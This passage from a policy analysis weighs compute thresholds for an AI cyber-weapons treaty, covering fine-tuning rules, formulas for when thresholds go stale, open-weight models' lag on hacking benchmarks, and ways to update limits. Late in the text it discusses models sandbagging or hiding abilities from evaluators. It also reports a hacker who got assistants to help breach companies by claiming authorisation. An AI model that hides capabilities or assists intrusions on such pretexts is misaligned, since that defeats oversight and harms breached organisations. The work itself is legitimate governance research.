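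General progress probably matters more for the ability to carry out a whole attack. A compute threshold suits this ability better, because general progress still takes a lot of compute. Specialised training matters more for separate tasks that a skilled attacker can combine. A frontier model with heavy security training should be more dangerous than either a frontier model without it or a small specialised model, and only the frontier model's developer can add that training unless others obtain the parameters.

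### Rules for modified models

European law treats further training differently depending on who does it. When the original developer does the training, the European Commission regards the result as the same model and counts the extra compute towards its total. If the model is above the systemic-risk threshold, the developer has to keep assessing the model's risks throughout its life. A frontier developer that gave its own model security training would therefore remain under the rules, however little compute the training took.

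When a person or company further trains another provider's model, the European Commission generally treats them as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a fixed limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission chose a relative limit because larger models need more compute to learn the same amount of new data, and because it did not want to treat small models more strictly. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the limit, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission also says that its approach may change.

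MIRI, by contrast, sets an absolute limit on post-training of 10^23 FLOP for both old and new models. The table compares both limits with the compute used in the two studies, as estimated above. It excludes the compute used to write the training records.

| | Cyber-Zero, 14 billion parameters | OpenAegis, assuming 100,000 long examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 5.2 × 10^19 FLOP | 4 × 10^21 FLOP |
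| Share of the base model's training | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| Share of the EU's one-third limit | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| Share of MIRI's limit | 0.05% | 4% |

Neither rule would cover either project. The OpenAegis researchers would have needed about 30 million maximum-length examples to reach the EU limit and 2.5 million to reach MIRI's, so the uncertainty about how much data they used doesn't affect this conclusion.

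The relative limit also allows more additional training as the original model's training compute increases. Someone who obtained the parameters of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP could use up to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP to train it for hacking without becoming its provider under the one-third test. That is more than three times the total training compute at which California's law counts a model as a frontier model. MIRI's absolute limit doesn't have this defect and would prohibit such a project long before it used that much compute.

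But MIRI's limit is 25 times the OpenAegis estimate. Both projects would also fall below the draft's 10^22 FLOP threshold for declaring a training run. MIRI expects inspectors to check that monitored runs use only algorithms from before the agreement. A specialised run could meet that requirement too, because training on solved tasks and training by reward are both well established. An agreement would also need to specify whether compute from successive rounds of post-training is counted together. If it isn't, an owner could stay under any limit by splitting the training into more rounds.

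An agreement that set a much lower limit for cyber training alone would have to define such training, and a developer's stated purpose is not a reliable guide. *Minerva* (2026) describes models trained with automatic checks to help defenders analyse threats. Its developers did not train the models to write exploits, but they warn that scores on exploit-related tests may rise anyway, because a model that understands vulnerabilities better is more useful to attackers as well as defenders.

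## Calculating when a fixed threshold goes stale

A threshold on total training compute can start in the right place and still go stale in two ways. Training a dangerous model comes to take less compute, until such models fall below the threshold and nobody examines them. Developers also use more compute to train their models, so more and more harmless models end up above the threshold. The first problem calls for a lower threshold and the second for a higher one, so it helps to calculate separately how fast each develops.

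### When dangerous models fall below the threshold

Suppose that the first model with some dangerous capability needed C operations, and that the parties set the threshold at T, somewhere below C. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a developer needs C/g^t after t years. The threshold covers such a model until that figure drops to T:

C / g^t = T, so t = log(C/T) / log(g)

The formula uses the logarithm of the margin, C/T, so each tenfold increase in the margin adds the same number of years before the threshold goes stale.

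The table starts from GPT-6 Astra, which finished AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run and took nearly 10^27 FLOP to train. The rates of 2 and 50 are the ends of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic efficiency, and 10 is its best guess.

| Threshold | Margin | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (California, New York) | 10 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
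| 10^25 (European Union) | 100 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.2 years |
| 10^24 (MIRI's draft) | 1,000 | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.8 years |

Under Epoch AI's best guess, a model that can do what GPT-6 Astra did on that range could fall below the American threshold by late 2027. This period is counted from the first model with the capability, regardless of when the treaty comes into force. Asia Society expects the talks between Washington and Beijing to take at least one to two years, and at g = 10 the talks alone would use up a 10- to 100-fold margin.

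Negotiators can also rearrange the formula to find the threshold that would last L years, which is T = C/g^L. If the compute needed starts at 10^27 FLOP and falls threefold a year, a threshold that lasts five years would be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If it falls tenfold a year, the threshold would be 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft begins to require declarations. If it falls fiftyfold a year, the threshold would be about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 chip at 50% utilisation can perform in under two hours. A fixed threshold that lasts five years is realistic only if progress is near the slow end of the range.

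The starting figure is also uncertain, because OpenAI may have used more compute than the capability required. If half as much would have been enough, the threshold goes stale 3.6 months sooner at g = 10 and 7.6 months sooner at g = 3. This uncertainty matters less than the uncertainty about g.

Distillation and specialised training can shorten the threshold's life in a different way. If one of them cuts the compute needed by a factor of s, once, the formula becomes:

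t = log(C / (s × T)) / log(g)

A tenfold saving in compute uses up a tenfold margin at once, however slowly algorithms improve afterwards, and reduces a hundredfold margin to tenfold. The security training in *Cyber-Zero* was worth about as much as a fourfold increase in compute on competition problems. A saving of that size would reduce a tenfold margin to 2.5, which at g = 10 would last about five months instead of a year.

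Nobody has shown savings this large for whole attacks. Some estimates of g, including Aaron Scher's catch-up rates, also come from models whose developers may already have used distillation. With those estimates, subtracting s as well could count part of the saving twice.

### How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

Nobody has measured g for hacking, but evaluators can measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Developers of open-weight models mostly have smaller training budgets, so the delay gives a rough idea of how soon a capability reaches people with less compute.

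AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability. That estimate is based on two models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Each model first tried 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest require at least ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

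AISI then ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the best closed models. V4-Pro therefore trailed the best closed models by more than seven months on whole attacks, and the headline range describes only GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open models on this test.

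The evidence has other limits. Only eight of the 70 short tasks are at expert level. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so its results probably understate their capability slightly. When a model stalls on the range, AISI can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has failed to keep track of a long plan. The closed models used for comparison all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will repeat the jump those two made.

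Moonshot released a stronger open-weight candidate, Kimi K3, on 16 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. The table gives results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
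| Overall ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run the attacker's own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it, so the delay measured by first completion was only three months. But one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, while the best closed models finished in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

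Other evaluators found delays of around half a year. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyber operations. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, closed models began to solve parts of it early in 2026, and Kimi K3 has now reached the same point. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index to place the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, where closed models stood six to seven months earlier.

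Whether any open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview depends on the task. The American developer that compared Zhipu's newest model with Mythos Preview in September found the two about equal only at building exploits. If that model was GLM-5.3, Barry's delay of six to seven months would put it slightly behind Mythos Preview across cyber tasks. No published test seems to show an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview at carrying out whole attacks.

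Attacks on websites may be further along. BB Arena, which sells security exercises for training AI, tests models on 100 private exercises in breaking into web applications without seeing the code. Its *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports that in November 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 22 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21. The two models ran at different reasoning settings. Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-6 Astra appears in the top five, so this is not a comparison with the strongest closed models.

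Models much weaker than Mythos Preview can also do harm. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models that the work was authorised, and they flagged only ten requests in over 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks the same person could now do this with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine. Uren doesn't test this claim, but AISI's results on short tasks make it plausible. If the parties want to prevent crimes of this kind, C has to be the compute used to train Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, and the threshold starts with less margin than the table assumes.

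### The record on CyberGym

CyberGym, the test OpenAegis took, measures how well a model reproduces known software flaws. It has a longer history than most cyber tests but covers only that one skill. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drew its 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects, and at first the best combinations of model and tools reproduced only about 20% of them.

The first and third scores below come from *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, and the others come from Xiaomi's own report.

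| Date | Model | Weights | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 17.9% |
| April 2026 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Open | 40.0% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 83.1% |
| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open | 94.0% |
| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Open | 95.1% |

Flash is the most interesting entry for a compute threshold because it is fairly small. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an earlier version that uses 15 billion parameters per token and was pre-trained on 27 trillion tokens, which works out to about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. MobileMasr's *Xiaomi Launches MiMo-V2.5* (2026) reports 48 trillion tokens for the next version, which is the same size, so the total rises to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, puts the cost of Flash's latest reinforcement learning at about $850,000. Even if all of that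 went on H100 time at $2 an hour and 50% utilisation, it would add less than 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

If Flash builds on the MiMo-V2.5 base model, its total is probably around 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one. Both thresholds were stale for reproducing known flaws by September 2026 at the latest, less than six months after Mythos Preview passed 80%.

However, the comparison with Mythos Preview is loose, because Xiaomi did not run Mythos Preview on its corrected version of CyberGym and had trained its own models on tasks of this type. On Xiaomi's private cyber test, *MiMo-V2.6* reports a rise from 0.0 for the previous Pro model to 80.2 for the new one. That jump looks more like an effect of new training material than steady improvement.

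CyberGym is also close to its ceiling. Several companies now report scores above 90%, and depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures have little to do with skill. Sometimes the model triggers a different flaw from the intended one, or the description doesn't match the official fix. Flash leads Pro by about 17 tasks out of 1,507, which could easily be noise.

Saturation distorts any delay measured on such a test. Once the leading model nears the maximum score, it can't show further progress, so followers appear to catch up even if the leader is still pulling ahead on harder work. A successor, CyberGym-E2E, has 920 tasks in which models must find, prove and repair flaws. It should be more informative until developers start training for it as well.

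### What a delay implies about the rate

A delay becomes a rate if both models' training compute is known. Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and m the delay in months. The implied yearly fall in compute is:

g = R^(12/m)

If a follower repeats a capability after six months with a tenth of the compute, g is 10², or 100. The result is very sensitive to the delay:

| Delay | Implied yearly fall, if the follower used a tenth of the compute |
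|---|---|
| 4 months | 1,000-fold |
| 6 months | 100-fold |
| 7 months | 52-fold |
| 10 months | 16-fold |

If the saving is tenfold, AISI's older range of six to ten months would imply a saving of 16-fold to 100-fold a year, and its newer range 52-fold to 1,000-fold. Tenfold is a reasonable guess. If Zhipu pre-trained GLM-5.2 on about 30 trillion tokens, as Xiaomi did with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, it used roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but 10^26 FLOP would be about 14 times as much.

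CyberGym scores imply an even less believable rate. If Mythos Preview also took 10^26 FLOP, MiMo-V2.6-Flash beat its score about five and a half months later with roughly a twentieth of the compute. The compute needed for a given score would then be falling several hundredfold a year, far faster than algorithms are improving. Comparing models from one company gives a more plausible rate. Flash more than doubled MiMo-V2.5-Pro's score within five months, with a little over half the pre-training compute if V2.5-Pro had the same pre-training as its successor. That implies a fall of at least fourfold a year, though the new security practice probably explains much of it.

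The larger figures are too high mainly because the follower has advantages that do not recur every year. It may have learned from the leader's outputs, in which case it benefited from the leader's compute as well as its own. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects Kimi K3's results with the American accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude. ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Xiaomi of the same thing over MiMo-V2.6. Neither accusation includes an estimate of the compute saved. The follower may also have trained specifically for the test, or the leader may have used compute wastefully. Evaluators also select open models that look strong, so the typical follower is slower than those tested.

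Suppose that these advantages together are worth a one-off factor of b. The compute ratio is then R = b × g^(m/12), and the underlying rate is:

g = (R/b)^(12/m)

With R at 10 and a delay of six months, g is 100 if the follower has no advantage, 11 if b is 3, and 4 if b is 5. An advantage of three to five is well within what distillation and specialised training have achieved on some tasks, so a six-month delay is compatible with Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, or a slower rate.

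The reason followers need less compute affects how long a threshold lasts when the margin is larger than 10. With a margin of 10, the threshold in the example lasts six months either way. With a margin of 100, it would last one year if needs fell 100-fold a year, but 2.2 years (log 20 / log 4) if the follower had a one-off advantage of 5 and needs then fell fourfold a year. Negotiators who attribute the whole reduction to efficiency gains will therefore underestimate how long a low threshold lasts.

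They could equally overestimate it. The one-off advantage may grow, for example if developers learn to distil long attacks. Xiaomi has also published about 7,000 training tasks with automatic graders that anyone can now use, and some of them are for cyber security.

### When harmless models rise above the threshold

A similar formula gives the time until ordinary training runs exceed a threshold. If a developer's largest run uses H operations and grows by a factor of r each year, it passes T after:

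t = log(T/H) / log(r)

GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that r is 5. On that trend, a leading developer would have passed 10^26 in early 2024, a year after GPT-4's release. Grok-3 passed it by a wide margin in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4, with 22 times GPT-4's compute. That is almost exactly fivefold growth a year, so the trend held, but compute rose in large steps. OpenAI's own training compute has grown more slowly, rising about 48-fold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, or threefold a year.

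Smaller developers reach a threshold later than the leaders. If every developer's compute budget grows at the same rate, one with a hundredth of the leader's compute reaches any threshold 2.9 years later at r = 5 and 4.2 years later at r = 3. Xiaomi's delay fits this estimate fairly well. In September 2026, MiMo-V2.6-Pro had less than a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's compute, and its 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training was just short of the European threshold that GPT-4 had passed three and a half years earlier. Xiaomi's next version will probably exceed that threshold.

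How much this matters depends on how many of the models above the threshold are harmless. Because algorithms improve, a general model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2028 is more likely to be able to attack a network than one trained with the same compute in 2024. For general-purpose models, false alarms should therefore become rarer with time, as long as the capability that worries the parties stays the same. That capability may change. If defenders use the best models to repair most of what an older model could exploit, the older model's level of skill stops being dangerous and the parties can safely raise the threshold.

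Some large models will be harmless for other reasons. A video generator may need a great deal of compute and be useless for hacking, and other models may be weak at hacking by design. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the offensive cyber skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). But flagging that model would not clearly be a false alarm, because it still solved 12 of BB Arena's 100 web exercises, as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot planned to publish its parameters. Someone else could then try to restore the missing skills with the kind of inexpensive training that produced OpenAegis.

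A threshold that only triggers testing can still work when many harmless models exceed it, but a cap blocks more harmless projects every year. The compute for a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million in 2024. If chips continue to deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, the same run will cost under $10 million in 2029, and the cap will stop many firms that have no interest in hacking.

Fixed thresholds also went stale in US controls on computer exports. During the 1990s the United States required licences for selling fast computers to certain countries, and measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In early 1994 it raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS, because the Cold War had ended and ordinary workstations were becoming faster than the old figure. From 1995, separate limits applied to a group of countries that included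 China and Russia.

| Announced | Military buyers | Civilian buyers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 | Machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too common to control |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | Desktop computers were about to pass 2,000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | Business servers with several ordinary processors |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Faster processors in the same kind of server |
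| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Buyers could link small machines into a powerful cluster |

The limit for military buyers rose about 42-fold in a little over five years, or roughly twofold a year. It stayed the same for almost four of those years, partly because a 1997 law made the president wait 180 days after telling Congress before raising the level at which exporters had to give notice of a sale. It was then revised four times in 18 months. In between, Apple could advertise its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as a machine that the government classed as a weapon.

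These revisions all responded to harmless machines above the limit, but the limits also did little to prevent dangerous uses of machines below it. American scientists had designed much of the existing nuclear arsenal on computers slower than 2,000 MTOPS. Under the 1995 limits, a Russian or Chinese weapons laboratory could have bought computers that fast without a licence if the laboratory passed as an ordinary customer.

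## Choosing between ways to keep a threshold current

The United States could revise its export limits on its own, but every change to a treaty threshold needs the rival's consent, and a side that gains from an outdated threshold can refuse. Negotiators therefore have to agree before signing on how the threshold will change. They have seven main options, most of which require the parties to disclose information they would rather keep secret.

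### Lowering the threshold every year

The simplest remedy is a timetable. The parties agree on a starting threshold T₀ and a yearly factor f, and after t years the threshold is:

T = T₀ / f^t

Neither side has to agree to anything further or disclose more than it would under a fixed threshold. If f matches the yearly fall in the compute that dangerous models need, the original margin lasts as long as inspectors can find the training runs.

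How long that is depends on the size of the clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out MIRI's draft, estimates how hard it is to locate data centres of different sizes. The table combines these estimates with a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP and assumes that each cluster trains for 90 days at 50% utilisation.

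| H100 chips | Compute in 90 days | How easy to find | Threshold gets this low, falling 3-fold a year | Falling 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP | Probably fairly easy | 10 months | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Unclear | 3 years | 17 months |
| 100 | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Difficult below this size | 5 years | 2.4 years |
| 16 | 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP | Very difficult | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |

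Monitoring probably stops working somewhere between 1,000 and 100 chips, so the timetable would last three to five years at the slower rate and about a year and a half to two and a half years at the faster one. Training with 8-bit numbers would double what each cluster can do, bringing those dates forward by about eight months at the slower rate and four at the faster. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training when they estimate that 16 chips could do 10^24 operations in two years, even at 50% utilisation.

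Several small clusters can also share one training run. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic such a run produces. It concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

The parties also have to choose f without knowing how fast the compute needed is falling. If the threshold falls threefold a year while the compute needed falls tenfold, a tenfold margin lasts 1.9 years, compared with one year for a fixed threshold. If instead the threshold falls tenfold a year while the compute needed falls threefold, after three years the threshold is 37 times lower than it needed to be, and a great many harmless models exceed it.

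Other proposals leave the timing to officials. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let a new international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. In MIRI's draft, the head of a technical body could change a threshold at once if delay would be a security risk, but the old threshold would return after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved the change. A timetable would keep lowering the threshold even if the parties deadlocked, which is the safer default if they can still agree to suspend it.

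### Following the largest training runs

A relative threshold usually rises. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) study one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, to find out how many models regulators would have to deal with.

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP and two had used more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the lower figure by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed the higher one. The relative threshold would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year in their median forecast, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. That number stays steady because developers have used roughly ten times as much compute in total on models ten times as large, so each tenfold range of sizes contains a similar number of models. The counts are probably too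 low because they come from a database of notable models, but the relative threshold's count is steady enough for an agency to plan its staffing around.

Setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run deals with harmless models that rise above a fixed threshold, but it lets dangerous models fall below the threshold sooner. GPT-6 Astra's training compute of nearly 10^27 FLOP would put the threshold at about 10^26 FLOP today. Suppose that the largest run grows fivefold a year and the compute needed to repeat what GPT-6 Astra did falls tenfold a year. The threshold would then rise fiftyfold a year relative to the compute needed, and a model with the same skill could fall below it after seven months. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would last a year. If the compute needed falls only threefold a year, the relative threshold would last ten months and the fixed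 one 2.1 years.

A relative threshold therefore suits evaluators who are looking for capabilities that no earlier model had. It also suits a duty to declare, because a rival's largest runs are the most likely to cause surprise. It can't work as a moving cap, because if nobody may exceed the largest run so far, the cap never rises.

The parties would also have to know the size of the largest run, which might be a secret government project. A state that hid such a project would keep the threshold low, and its rival would have to submit more models. A state could also raise the threshold for everyone by wasting compute on one enormous run. Basing the threshold on the fifth-largest run would make this more expensive.

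*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, proposes a relative threshold based on test scores. Regulators would examine models in the upper percentiles of regularly updated benchmarks, sorted by type of model. They would therefore examine a small model if its scores were unusually high. But a model that can break into a network would drop out of the top group once enough other models could do the same, even though it would be just as dangerous to an unpatched network.

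### Measuring in effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. At least two companies have used it in their safety frameworks, which are published policies for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required new tests each time effective compute quadrupled. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from later that year, required them each time it doubled.

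Each company was comparing new models with its own earlier ones. It knew its training methods and could use its own experiments to estimate the gain. If the estimate was wrong, the company would only test a little too early or too late. Rival states would have to agree on the gain for models whose training methods they can't see.

Suppose a treaty sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP in 2024 terms, and a developer trains a model in 2026 with 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the model's effective compute is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold, but if efficiency improves tenfold a year, it is 10^27 FLOP, ten times the threshold. Epoch AI's range for the yearly gain (2 to 50) gives a multiplier of 4 to 2,500 over those two years.

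More data might not end the argument. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes two ways to measure the gain from individual models. Researchers can look for a later model that matches an earlier one with less compute, or measure how much capability has risen for the same compute. Both methods depend on which models the researchers pick, so each government could choose the comparison that favoured its own developers.

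If the parties agreed on one gain g for everybody, the rule would require C × g^t to stay below T. This is the same as requiring C to stay below T/g^t, which is the falling timetable again. The unit would make the treaty harder to read without changing which models it covers.

Estimating each developer's efficiency gain separately would be more accurate, since the best developers get more from the same compute. Inspectors could train small models with the developer's training recipe and with a public one, then compare the results. But developers guard their recipes, and one that wanted a low figure could hand over an old recipe. Small comparisons would also miss gains that appear only in large runs, including much of the Transformer's advantage. Effective compute is a sensible way for a company to decide when to test its next model, but using it as a treaty unit would lead to frequent disputes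 over the size of each developer's gain.

### Setting a lower threshold for cyber training

Executive Order 14110 set the developers' threshold at 10^23 operations, instead of 10^26, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This threshold is a thousand times lower because, as Cohere points out, biological models usually take far less compute than large language models. Security training also takes little compute, so it seems natural to set a lower threshold for it too.

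A simple program can separate biological sequences from English or computer code, because DNA data consists of long strings of four letters and protein data uses about twenty. But Cohere warned that developers could keep the share of sequence data low enough to avoid the stricter threshold.

Security data is much harder to separate from ordinary code, because an exploit is a program. Attackers can locate a flaw by reading the report that developers use to repair it. Programmers often add a test to confirm that a repair worked, and that test may contain the input that triggered the flaw. The training data for a model that writes and debugs software will include a great deal of this material.

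A rule about what a model was "mainly" trained on would also miss the known cases. If OpenAegis was trained on 13 billion tokens of security records, as estimated earlier, and its base model on 36 trillion tokens, the records made up about 0.04% of the data.

An agreement could instead restrict code in general, which inspectors could recognise more easily. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an agreement might limit code to 5% of a model's training data, with the aim of preventing models that can automate AI research. This limit would do little about hacking, because 5% of a training set of 36 trillion tokens is 1.8 trillion, well over 100 times the estimate for OpenAegis's security records. It would also damage coding assistants, which are among the most useful AI products.

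The parties could instead limit the absolute amount of compute used for security training. To cover OpenAegis, the limit would have to be below about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips at 50% utilisation can do in six days. Inspectors could not expect to find such a small run at an undeclared site. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version as a separate covered model only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations. That is about 7,500 times the OpenAegis estimate.

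At declared sites, it might be easier to define cyber training by what the developer rewards. A developer who trains a model to crash programs or take over machines needs an automatic check for success, and inspectors can look for that check in the training code. Companies that train models to find and repair flaws use the same checks, so discovering such a check should lead to a declaration or a test instead of a ban. The rule would still miss a model trained only to imitate records of past attacks.

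### Restricting research into better algorithms

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues propose to keep the compute requirement from falling by restricting research into better ways of training general-purpose models, ways of spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. Research on a single application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Developers could use only approved techniques in training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each run before it started.

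Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Suppose that efficiency had been improving tenfold a year and that progress slowed in proportion to effort. At a tenth of the effort, efficiency would improve 1.26-fold a year (10^0.1), and a tenfold margin would last ten years instead of one. Progress is unlikely to be this steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, so one comparable discovery could use up most of that margin.

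To enforce the restrictions, governments would have to watch people as well as computers. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors, and AI systems that review a company's code.

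Monitoring computers would miss a lot of research. Scher cites a study that found developers produced about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Larger tests would be easier to detect, and researchers need them because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

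Inspectors have a better chance of catching a discovery when someone tries to use it. A secret group might invent a more efficient training method, but the group couldn't use that method on a large declared cluster if inspectors compared the training code with the approved list. This check protects against very large runs but helps less against a small hacking model, which the group could train on its own chips.

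AI systems that do research would make enforcement harder, because a secret project staffed mostly by copies of a model has fewer people who might talk to an inspector or become whistleblowers. One advantage, according to Scher, is that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

Those objections are serious. Scher warns that governments could misuse the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it in this case because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. That defence doesn't apply to an agreement about hacking. Cyber skill has grown largely out of general progress in AI, so the parties would have to police most of the field to control one part of it. Developers could still distil existing models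 or give them security training with methods already on the approved list. Research controls are therefore out of proportion to a cyber agreement, unless the parties want them for some other reason.

### Testing for the capability itself

AI developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds for their own safety frameworks. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gives two reasons. Capabilities are more closely connected to harm than compute is, and developers can measure them more easily than they can estimate risk.

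A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compared its members' cyber thresholds. Most cover either helping people with little expertise or carrying out a whole attack without human help. A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. One of Meta's thresholds is the automated takeover of a company-sized network with best-practice protection.

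A treaty would need tighter wording. The Forum says that "significant" help and "state of the art" security have no settled meaning. It also notes that the frameworks generally don't discuss how a model might help highly skilled hackers, although rival governments would probably worry most about those hackers.

A usable clause would be more like the instructions for an experiment. For example, a model might count as dangerous if, with its safeguards off, it took administrative control of an agreed simulated network at least once in 30 attempts, using agreed tools and no more than 100 million tokens per attempt. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing all 10 attempts, but only a 4% chance of failing all 30. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so 30 attempts at that price would cost about $5,000.

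MIRI's draft reduces the risk of testing too late by letting the technical body examine copies of a model partway through training and pause the run. Checking these copies would reveal a gradual rise in skill. But Claude Mythos Preview's cyber ability changed a good deal late in its development, so evaluators would also have to test close to the end. The Forum describes testing before and after developers add safeguards, and again as close to release as possible.

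Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. CyberGym was on the Forum's February 2026 list of benchmarks its members had cited, and Xiaomi reported a score of 95% on it that September. Both Astra models already finish AISI's hardest range in every completed run. Scores can also rise because a model has seen the answers in its training data. A treaty body would therefore need a steady supply of unpublished tests, and neither state would trust tests that its rival had written and could train on. Each side could supply half of the tests under seal.

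The Forum suggests that developers use compute to decide which models to examine, then compare each one with a reference model. A treaty body that did this could replace the test without changing the standard, because evaluators would run both models on the new test and ask whether the new model was clearly better.

A state may still refuse to take part, since its rival could learn from a score how good a possible weapon is, and anyone who handles the model during the test might copy it. In MIRI's draft, officials of the technical body would run the tests and could give governments a summary, but no government would get access to another's model. A yes-or-no result would reveal even less than a summary.

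A developer could also deliberately make a model do badly, by training it to fail or by withholding useful tools. Some models may hide their abilities without being told to, which the Forum lists as an unsolved problem for evaluators. Scher adds that evaluators can't currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Taking over the test network is strong evidence that a model can attack other networks, but a model that fails may be safe or may have abilities that the test didn't reveal.

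### Using test results to move the compute threshold

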